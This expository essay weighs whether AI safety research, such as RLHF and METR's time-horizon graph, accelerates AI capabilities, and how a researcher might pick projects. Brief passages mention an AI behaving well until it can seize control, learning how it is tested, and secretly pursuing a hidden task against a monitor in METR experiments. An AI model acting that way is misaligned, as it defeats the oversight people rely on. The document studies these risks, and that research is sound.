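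The company may also misjudge the risk. If safety work prevents the failures of weak systems but not those of powerful ones, each new model looks safe until a powerful one fails. Without the work, accidents with weak systems might have made those systems unprofitable or frightened their developers. This effect is worst if alignment is very hard and the people in charge do not realise it. The benefit of more research is much larger if alignment is within reach and the outcome is close, because the research could then determine whether a system is safe or fatal.

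Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the danger might remain even after alignment succeeds. He thinks artificial superintelligence is dangerous mainly because its raw power would make dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than because it might escape human control. Practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to investors and more acceptable to governments, so in his view much of it speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. In the example, suppose that half of the initial 20 percent risk comes from people misusing obedient systems. Alignment work could halve the other 10 points and still leave a risk of 15 percent, while obedient systems would become more common.

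It is reasonable to distrust an argument that people should avoid an improvement because others will respond badly to it, if nobody can say who would respond or how much. Here, developers have an obvious reason to respond, because they can sell a system that customers trust. But their response would have to be large to outweigh the improvement, and it cannot be large if they would have deployed the system anyway.

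Another defence is that alignment research is much more likely to prevent humanity's destruction than to cause it. The research would cause it by helping someone build a fatal superintelligence that would not otherwise have been built. But if researchers are close enough for extra alignment research to make the difference, someone will probably build it even without that research. This argument is persuasive if several companies are competing to build superintelligence, but weaker if governments might stop them.

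### The climber who is bound to fall

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn the worry about deployment into an argument against safety measures in general. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk cannot prevent the fall, but it lets her climb higher first, so giving it to her makes the fall fatal when it would otherwise have broken a bone.

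Their argument about AI has four premises:

- AI will certainly have a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful they expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they expect the world to be.
- They expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they do not.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

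If all four premises are true, people should not take the safety measures. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false.

Rejecting the premise that failure is certain, which looks like the easiest one to reject, is not enough to show that safety measures save lives on average. Suppose that without them, an early failure kills 10,000 people and ends the development of dangerous AI. With them, AI becomes much more powerful, and a failure would kill a million. The measures then save lives on average only if they keep the probability of the later failure below 1 percent. Safety has to improve faster than the possible damage grows.

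Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI's power to protect people can keep up with its power to harm them. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and each improvement is harder to make than the last, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if protection did keep up, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a disaster.

Another possible reply is that people can limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept many ordinary measures of this kind, but warn that some also change when failures happen. If damage grows at an increasing rate over time, more uncertainty about the date of failure raises the expected damage. Suppose the damage equals the square of the years until failure. A failure in exactly five years does 25 units of damage. An equal chance of failure after two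 or eight years has the same average date but does (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 units on average. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that handles fixed to the rock could both help the climber go up and slow her fall, so she might climb higher and still be safer.

The most serious difficulty is that minimising the damage of the first failure can make the total damage worse. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this themselves with a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. If it is saved, the first attack hits the town instead and kills more people, but the total death toll falls by 2,000. They answer that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan, and that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions against a larger one.

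The argument therefore depends on whether an early failure would stop or slow AI progress. If an early accident kills 10,000 people and companies carry on as before, leaving out the safety measure has added 10,000 deaths and prevented none. If a later failure would kill a million, the accident prevents more deaths on average than it causes once it lowers the chance of that failure by more than one percentage point. That is a small reduction, but it must also offset any risk added by the missing safety measure. Nobody knows how governments and companies would react to such an accident, and many moral views hold that deliberately leaving people exposed to it is wrong.

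### Safety measures that only careful companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a forum post from 2026, describes how safety research could raise the probability of catastrophe, or "P(doom)", through competition between companies. Without regulation, careful companies adopt new safety measures and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them. Investors favour the faster companies, and more capable AI helps them improve their next models. A reckless company therefore becomes more likely to take the lead.

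Suppose a careful company has a 60 percent chance of building the first superintelligence, with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and a reckless company has a 40 percent chance, with a 20 percent risk:

**0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percent**

A new safety method halves the careful company's risk but slows it down, so its chance of being first falls to 40 percent. The reckless company does not use the method:

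**0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 20 = 13 percent**

If a law makes both companies use the method, both risks halve and neither company gains an advantage, so the total risk is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5 percent. The post therefore recommends more spending on advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets. A commenter agreed that many people in AI safety choose research because it interests them, not because it is the best way to lower the risk.

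The post's author thinks the weakest premise may be that careful companies develop capabilities more slowly. Safety tests use computing power, and a failed test can force a company to retrain a model. Careful companies may also refuse profitable contracts. But the slowdown has to be large to outweigh the safety gain. In the example, the method still lowers the total risk if the careful company keeps at least a 52 percent chance of being first.

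The argument also fails for methods that a reckless company would adopt out of self-interest. A method that makes a product more reliable can pay for itself, so both companies use it and neither falls behind. Nielsen worries about this kind of method because it makes AI easier to sell. If a method costs money and does nothing for customers, only careful companies use it, and they fall behind. The two harms therefore tend to come from different projects, and counting both in full against the same project would usually overstate its danger. A researcher can find out which harm is more likely by asking whether a developer who cared only about profit would use the result.

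## Two disputed cases: training on human feedback and measuring AI progress

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an alignment technique that even a developer interested only in profit would want. It starts with a pretrained language model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

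OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT. People who think ChatGPT dangerously sped up AI progress therefore partly blame the safety researchers who developed the technique.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and defended that work in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had never expected RLHF to solve alignment, because people have trouble judging the consequences of an advanced AI system's actions, and a system could behave well until it was able to take control. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in fixing its deeper problems. He wanted to show that the basic method worked so that people would start fixing those problems.

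He saw several benefits. Once RLHF exists, researchers can study how it actually fails. More ambitious proposals use the same components, including debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which is right. Putting a theory into practice also builds engineering skill that helps with very different alignment methods.

Christiano thought the harm was small because RLHF mattered little to AI companies' income at the time. He thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have built RLHF by the time it became commercially important. He also thought avoiding RLHF would build up an overhang and make spending rise more abruptly later. He compared avoiding it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

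In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. He did not dismiss this effect, but he thought losing a week in 2018 did little harm because few people were working to reduce AI risk then.

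The objection he found most convincing was that starting early on RLHF may have brought less benefit than he had hoped. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not go well on models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on a smaller model, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods better suited to small models.

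### From $10 billion to a few weeks

The main critic in the comments was apparently the Oliver in Christiano's footnote. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF, because he saw it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

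Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT caused excitement because people had not noticed how good language models already were, and that they would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment had happened earlier as a result, and how much earlier. He also listed other events that could be given credit, such as the founding of OpenAI and decisions by Google's leadership. He argued that if each had as large an effect as the critic supposed, the total would be far more than the actual variation in AI investment.

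A later comment showed that this last argument was too strong. When causes are independent, their variances add up rather than the sizes of their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, as many as 100 independent causes could each raise or lower it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

The critic then compared the $10 billion with total AI investment. He guessed that AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it could vary by about 50 percent from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that.

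Another commenter thought the total was too high. If a company pays an average salary of $300,000 and spends twice that on equipment for each worker, $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 AI workers, a large part of the staff of a big technology company. This commenter estimated that all the major companies together spend about $50 billion. Adding the critic's figure of $100 billion for new companies gives $150 billion, of which $10 billion is about 7 percent.

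Christiano had not realised how broadly the critic was defining AI investment. On that definition, $10 billion was a rise of 2 to 5 percent, which he readily accepted. He guessed that such a rise would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

He did not give a calculation, but the figures fit his guess elsewhere that 10 percent more capabilities researchers would speed up progress by 3 percent. If money works the same way, a 2 to 5 percent rise speeds up progress by 0.6 to 1.5 percent. That brings progress forward by 0.3 to 0.8 weeks if the rise lasts one year, and by 0.9 to 2.3 weeks if it lasts three.

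The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected companies to aim much of the new money directly at AGI, so he thought each dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

He also worried about the growing number of competitors. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leaders of existing AGI companies, and thought regulation would be harder to pass with both racing. Another commenter replied that huge companies often welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors cannot.

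By this point the two estimates for ChatGPT differed by a factor of about five at the midpoints of their ranges. The estimates for RLHF were much further apart. Attributing half of the critic's 8 to 16 weeks to RLHF gives 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano gave no figure for RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect, but if supervised training would have achieved 90 percent of that effect, RLHF's share of his one to four weeks is one to three days.

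The figures also don't include how much RLHF helped safety. Christiano guessed that faster capabilities are ten times as bad as faster safety research is good. At that ratio, the early development of RLHF would have to bring safety research forward by 10 days to make up for speeding up capabilities by one day, and by 40 weeks to make up for four weeks. If the ratio used to be much lower, as he believes, his own work is easier to justify.

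### Would supervised training have done as well?

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate good answers. Christiano thought that a ChatGPT trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect, because the important changes were that OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use. The critic thought supervised training would have been much more laborious and would have given OpenAI less control, especially over controversial statements, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought their biggest problem was that the underlying models were much weaker.

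Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison of training with and without RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and used RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which 003 was only modestly better. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, and a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another commenter was unimpressed by 002 in several small Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, but found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation on the day it came out.

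The comparison has several weaknesses. Both 002 and 003 use a newer pretrained model than the original GPT-3, so some of the big early improvement may have come from pretraining. OpenAI may also have used different data for 003. Because 002 already relied on people's ratings, comparing it with 003 tests only the reinforcement learning step and is poor evidence about what would have happened if nobody had collected human feedback.

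The critic found stronger evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, in its search engine, Bing. Sydney became notorious for hostile replies, and the writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic argued that, if Gwern was right, RLHF determined whether a chatbot was viable as a product.

Christiano thought Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, which he did not see even in 002 or an early 2022 version of Google's chatbot LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF. The critic agreed that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more catastrophically than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF. Sydney's ability to search the web also complicates the case, because users could plant pages in the search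 results to influence its replies.

The evidence from the OpenAI models comes from ordinary prompts, which show how good a typical answer is, while many of Sydney's worst replies came when people were trying to provoke it. One commenter suggested that RLHF has a modest advantage in producing good answers and a bigger one in avoiding bad answers. This would explain both observations, and it is the best argument for the critic's view, because a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers. But a single chatbot is weak evidence for it, particularly when outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained that chatbot.

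UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, and the critic raised his estimate of its impact by half. RLHF also became a standard way to train chatbots, so it was clearly useful. But its usefulness fits Christiano's view as well as the critic's, because if many companies wanted the technique, one of them would probably have developed it before long.

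Reinforcement learning has since become even more important, but this is not clear evidence that RLHF sped up AI a great deal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the recent gains in coding and mathematics came in areas where a computer can check the answer automatically. Developers do not need human ratings for this kind of training. RLHF may have led them to it sooner by making reinforcement learning on language models familiar, but the success of the training alone does not show that it did.

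We also cannot tell from later events who else would have developed RLHF, or when. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano expected that he would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. The critic would have been more convinced by RLHF teams at companies with no connection to Christiano, but the only other company he knew of with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

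### What METR's graph measures

Unlike RLHF, a test of AI capabilities such as Project Q can speed up progress only through how people respond to it. The best-known example is a graph from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. One task is to pick the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds. A much harder one, which takes about eight hours, is to repair a neural network after someone has scrambled the numbers it uses to represent words. For each AI system, METR fits a curve of this form:

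**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)**

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs, and *b* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the system has a 50 percent chance of success. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the system has an 80 percent chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task.

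The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

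*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with models such as OpenAI's o3. METR's newest version of this measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news outlet The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

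Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate. *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated tenfold growth from METR's January 2026 figures. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. The reported November figure shows no slowdown yet.

Models do less well at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

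Researchers know the growth rate more precisely than they know any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

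Very long tasks were a particular weakness of the older versions. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Soon afterwards, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Equal jumps on the graph are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute to 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

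A week-long horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a week of an ordinary employee's work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge of what happened before. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from general capability scores with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. An investor who treats the graph as a measure of office work may therefore put more money into AI than its abilities justify.

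### Does the graph speed up AI?

In 2026, a researcher who had written one of METR's tasks argued in a forum post that the graph probably increases existential risk. The researcher was less proud of the work after seeing who had used it. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was this one. They extrapolated from it to predict that AI agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028, a year of it by 2034 and a century of it by 2037. The researcher thought the graph had probably brought AI companies more funding, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another.

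Sequoia's essay is good evidence that investors know the graph and use it to argue for spending, but weaker evidence that they spend more because of it. Investors who already favour AI will cite whatever supports their view, and they also have products and sales figures to base decisions on.

The post's other argument compares the graph with Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of a chip company, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies accepted it as the industry's normal rate of progress and invested enough to keep up, because anyone slower would fall behind. METR's graph could have the same effect if developers expect their competitors to reach the next doubling on time, even if no developer trains a model on METR's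 tasks.

A commenter replied that the trend is older than the graph. METR published the graph on 19 March 2025, so it cannot have influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet or any earlier model. METR researcher David Rein recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that a colleague drew the first version in December 2024, using that year's models, and found that the horizon was doubling every four months. METR added older models later, which produced the slower seven-month average. The faster growth had therefore begun before METR published the graph.

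Estimates differ on whether growth sped up again after publication. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to August, which would mean growth became 37 percent faster. But if the doubling time was already four months in 2024, as Rein remembers, growth did not speed up. Companies were also doing much more reinforcement learning in 2025, which could explain a faster rate even if the graph had no effect.

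The reply is good evidence that the graph did not start the trend, but the graph could still be helping to keep it going. Chips were also improving before companies treated Moore's law as a schedule. If the graph works the same way, the trend will continue when it would otherwise have slowed. Comparing the rates before and after March 2025 cannot rule this out.

The commenter also compared the trend to a law of physics, arguing that capabilities depend on computing power and data, not on anyone's will. But somebody has to decide to pay for the computing power. Rein sees the trend as closer to an economic model, in which companies with limited resources compete to train better systems.

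The arithmetic from the ChatGPT dispute helps gauge the possible harm. If 1 percent more investment speeds up progress by 0.3 percent, the graph would have to raise total AI investment by about 0.9 percent for a year to bring powerful AI one day closer. That day would add about 55 microdooms at the odds used in the earlier model based on arrival dates.

The 36 microdooms of harm we invented for Project Q would then correspond to about 16 hours of acceleration, or a 0.6 percent rise in a year's investment. A graph that leading investors cite could conceivably have that much effect, but an ordinary test that few people outside AI research hear of would have far less. A researcher planning a project like Q should therefore consider how famous it is likely to become.

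### Why METR measures capabilities

METR mainly worries that AI systems could automate much of AI research and make progress extremely fast. Rein told AXRP that a single organisation might then gain enormous power. Safety tests might also stop working before anyone noticed, for instance if an AI system learned how its developers were testing it. METR concentrates on software and machine learning partly because AI systems would need these skills to automate AI research.

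In September 2025, Rein said METR would become much more concerned at a horizon of roughly 40 hours. According to Faisal, the best models reached about that level 14 months later. METR has since looked for the acceleration directly. Its heavily redacted study of Anthropic, released in early November 2026, found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. The graph had indicated earlier that such a study would be needed.

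Safety researchers can use the trend to decide which problems to work on before they become urgent. In January 2026, Cotra used it to forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought the forecast was much too low, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but it was specific enough that she could see the mistake within two months and correct it.

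Governments use METR's work too. METR partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the graph is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a major review of the science of AI capabilities and risks.

The METR graph has also reached a wider audience. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who described the graph as many people's first introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal. They may go on to support safety measures or to invest in AI, so reaching more of them could help or harm.

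The critical post accepted that governments seem to learn from the graph, and called this the best argument against its own conclusion. But it argued that the graph gives investors and AI companies more useful information than it gives the public, since people who use AI every day already have a fair idea of what it can do. This is less convincing for a trend than for current abilities, because using a chatbot today doesn't show someone that in a year it will be able to complete tasks ten times as long.

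The post's author did not object to most of METR's other work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which one AI system secretly pursues a second task while carrying out its assigned one, and another system tries to catch it. The author favoured tests like these because developers who try to do well on them make AI easier to monitor, whereas trying to do well on the time-horizon tasks makes AI more capable. METR has therefore done work resembling both Project P and Project Q, and the objection applies only to the work resembling Project Q.

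More of the graph's harm than of its benefit would probably have happened without METR. Investors would still have seen capable products and plenty of other test results, but governments would have had more trouble replacing an independent organisation that tests models from competing companies with the same method. If so, the graph looks better after discounting the harm and benefit that would have happened anyway.

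### What evidence would settle the disputes

Some of these disagreements are about measurable facts. Others are about what would have happened otherwise, where evidence can narrow the plausible answers but rarely settles the question.

| Question | Kind | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is RLHF much better than supervised training for a chatbot? | Fact | The same pretrained model trained both ways, with ordinary and hostile users |
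| When would somebody else have used RLHF in a successful chatbot? | Counterfactual | Research plans at OpenAI and its competitors from 2020 to 2022 |
| How much investment did ChatGPT bring forward? | Counterfactual | Company budgets from just before and just after its release |
| Which safety research started sooner because of RLHF? | Counterfactual | The history of later projects and what held them up |
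| How long are the tasks AI can complete? | Fact | More long tasks with measured human times, and data from real workplaces |
| Do investors and developers act on METR's graph? | Fact | Investment memos and companies' internal targets |
| Would AI progress be slower without the graph? | Counterfactual | Progress on similar skills that no famous graph tracks |

Researchers could run the first experiment today with an old, openly available model. If supervised training matched RLHF even against hostile users, most of the critic's case against RLHF would fail, regardless of ChatGPT's effect on investment. If RLHF performed much better, the critic would still have to show that nobody else would have used it soon.

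Company budgets would help show how much of the $10 billion was a response to ChatGPT. If Google had already approved a large increase for 2023 before it saw ChatGPT, less of the later spending was a response to it. But even with complete records, people could disagree about what managers would have done a year later without ChatGPT. Christiano noticed that he and the critic differed on this in general. He usually expects technology to follow from underlying conditions such as cheaper computing, while the critic gives more weight to chance and individual decisions, so they would interpret an ambiguous budget differently.

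Mathematics might be a useful comparison for judging the graph's effect. METR found fairly similar time horizons in mathematics and software, and computers can check answers in both. If developers treat the graph as a target, their models' progress in software should have sped up relative to mathematics after March 2025. Visual computer use, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, would be a less informative comparison because those tasks depend on how well a model interprets images. The comparison with mathematics would still miss any effect on total investment in AI, since that money improves both skills.

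Both cases also involve a disagreement about values and strategy that none of this evidence would settle. ChatGPT and the graph each showed people sooner how capable AI had become. Christiano thinks learning this earlier may be worth a week of faster progress, and one commenter on his post expected the shock of new AI products to increase public support for regulation. The critic of RLHF expected the resulting race to make regulation harder. They could agree on the number of weeks and still disagree about whether to count them as a benefit or a harm in the formula.

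## Comparing a project with the best available option

The researcher can use each invented project's benefit, harm and share to calculate its net value and how far that value falls below the best project's.

| Project | Calculation | Net value (microdooms) | Shortfall | Percentage of the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: monitoring method | (40 − 4) × 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 90 |
| Q: capabilities test | (60 − 36) × 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 60 |
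| R: audit tool | (30 − 5) × 0.8 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Q has the largest benefit, but R has the largest net value, so R is the project to compare the others with. P is worth less than R mainly because other people would do half of it anyway. Even with no acceleration harm, P would be worth 40 × 0.5 = 20, the same as R. Q is worth less than R because of its harm. If that harm were half as large, Q would be worth (60 − 18) × 0.5 = 21 and would rank first.

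P and R are so close in value that a small correction could reverse their ranking. If R's share is 0.7 rather than 0.8, R is worth 17.5 and P is the better choice.

### What counts as the maximum

Suppose the researcher hears of option S, a hard theoretical problem whose solution would have a net value of 60 microdooms. She has a 30 percent chance of solving it, and a failed attempt is worth nothing, so the expected value of S for her is 0.3 × 60 = 18 microdooms.

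P now looks poor or good depending on the comparison. Someone who is sure to solve S could avert 60 microdooms, and P achieves only 30 percent of that. But the best option open to this researcher is still R, and P achieves 90 percent of R's value. The 30 percent figure matters to a funder who can hire anyone in the field. It is useless as a standard for the researcher's own choice, because none of her options would avert 60 microdooms.

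Knowing about S can still help her. Suppose a colleague has an 80 percent chance of solving S and would otherwise do work worth 20 microdooms. If she persuades the colleague to switch, the gain is 0.8 × 60 − 20 = 28 microdooms, more than she would achieve by working on R for a year.

The best option today can also differ from the best option in hindsight. If we treat R's 20 microdooms as certain, the best choice in hindsight is S if she would have solved it and R if she would not. On average, that is worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 microdooms. She cannot expect to achieve 32 without knowing whether she can solve S, so choosing R is not a mistake even if she later discovers that she could have solved it. The difference of 12 microdooms is the most she should pay to find out in advance. (The yardstick itself is probably somewhat too high, since picking the highest estimate favours overestimates.)

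### How long to look for something better

Suppose a month's trial would show whether she can solve S, but would displace other work worth 3 microdooms. If she does the trial and then picks the better option, she can expect 32 − 3 = 29 microdooms, compared with 20 if she starts on R immediately. The trial is worth doing even though S has a lower expected value than R.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, found a general rule for such problems. Imagine several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside. Opening a box costs something, and the searcher can keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, *z*, which is the reward she would need to have already for opening the box to be no better and no worse than leaving it closed. If delays don't matter, *z* satisfies:

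**cost of opening the box = average of max(reward − *z*, 0)**

The searcher should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once she has found a reward larger than the reservation price of every box still closed. If a box has a probability *p* of containing a reward *V* and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs *c*, the formula becomes:

***z* = *V* − *c* / *p***

For S, *z* is 60 − 3 / 0.3 = 50. We can add option T, a speculative idea with a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 microdooms, which also costs 3 to investigate.

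| Option | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value before search cost | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 10 percent | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| S | 30 percent | 60 | 18 | 50 |
| R | certain | 20 | 20 | 20 |

She should investigate the options in reverse order of expected value. She should look into T first and stop if it works, because T would then be worth 100 microdooms, more than the 50 from S. If T fails, she should try S, and if that fails too, do R. This plan has an expected value of 33.1 microdooms, compared with 32.8 for starting with S.

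Long shots should be investigated first because a failure wastes only the effort of investigating, while a success ends the search. In Weitzman's own example, a company chooses between two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, and otherwise saves nothing. After allowing for delays and interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But a company that can develop both should start with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. In both examples the order makes little difference, and the researcher gains far more from investigating S and T at all.

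How long she should search depends on how much projects differ in value. Suppose she gives up 2 microdooms of impact to investigate each new idea, and the average idea is worth 20. If half of the ideas are worth 10 and half are worth 30, the reservation price is 30 − 2 / 0.5 = 26, so she should stop as soon as she finds one worth 30. If 19 ideas in 20 are worth 10 and the other is worth 210, the reservation price is 210 − 2 / 0.05 = 170, so she should turn down even a project worth 30 and keep looking.

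That search would take 20 investigations on average and forgo 40 microdooms of impact, as much as two years of work on R would achieve. A person with one year cannot finish it alone, and Weitzman warns that the rule doesn't account for a deadline. Other people's searches can help. For MxS's *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (2025), interviewers asked 48 experts which projects would do most to reduce AI risk over the next two years, and collected 208 proposals. Spending a day on each would still take most of a working year.

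Real research also breaks some of the rule's other assumptions. Learning that S is too hard may reveal something about similar problems, which is a reason to try it earlier. A researcher can also abandon an investigation halfway and avoid the remaining work, or start a project without investigating it first. Doval (2017) shows in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* that letting the searcher take a box unopened can change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

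Some practical advice amounts to making it quick and easy to look for a better project. The heuristics in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (Orpheus16 and danesherbs, 2023) include whether feedback arrives within a day or a week, whether existing models can make experiments 10 to 100 times faster, and how easily the researcher could leave the project for a better one.

### Missing a multiplier

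Search is even more valuable if a project's impact is the product of many factors. *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers* (Kwa, 2022) gives the example of Ana, a software engineer who spends a tenth of her income on socks for her colleagues. Giving the socks to homeless people would do 40 times as much good, and giving them to the poorest people in the world would do 10 times as much good as that. Ana could also switch from socks to cash, from cash to malaria nets, and from helping people to helping farmed animals. She could earn more, donate more, and take the risk of founding a charity or company. Kwa's eight factors multiply to about 20 million.

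If Ana does everything except the last step, which is worth a factor of 10, she still does 2 million times as much good as she did with the socks. But she loses 90 percent of what she could have achieved, and she would lose the same share however many of the other factors she got right.

A commenter thought real differences in impact were much less extreme, because every action has indirect effects that narrow the gap. Someone replied, mostly in agreement, that the indirect effects of giving socks to colleagues are probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity. Another commenter pointed out that many factors are small, and that missing a factor of 1.5, for example, loses only a third of the impact.

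People also disagreed about which personal choices reduce someone's impact by a whole factor. One commenter thought that having a child or living in a particular city usually makes someone only a little less efficient. The reply was that moving to the San Francisco Bay Area could double the impact of some safety researchers, and that academics may spend more than half of their effort on unimportant problems, grant applications and politics. An academic who was considering having a child objected that many very effective people are academics or parents, and Kwa edited the post to say that academia can be good or bad for impact. A choice may reduce impact by 5 percent or 50 percent depending on the person's field and job, so a general list of sacrifices is a poor guide.

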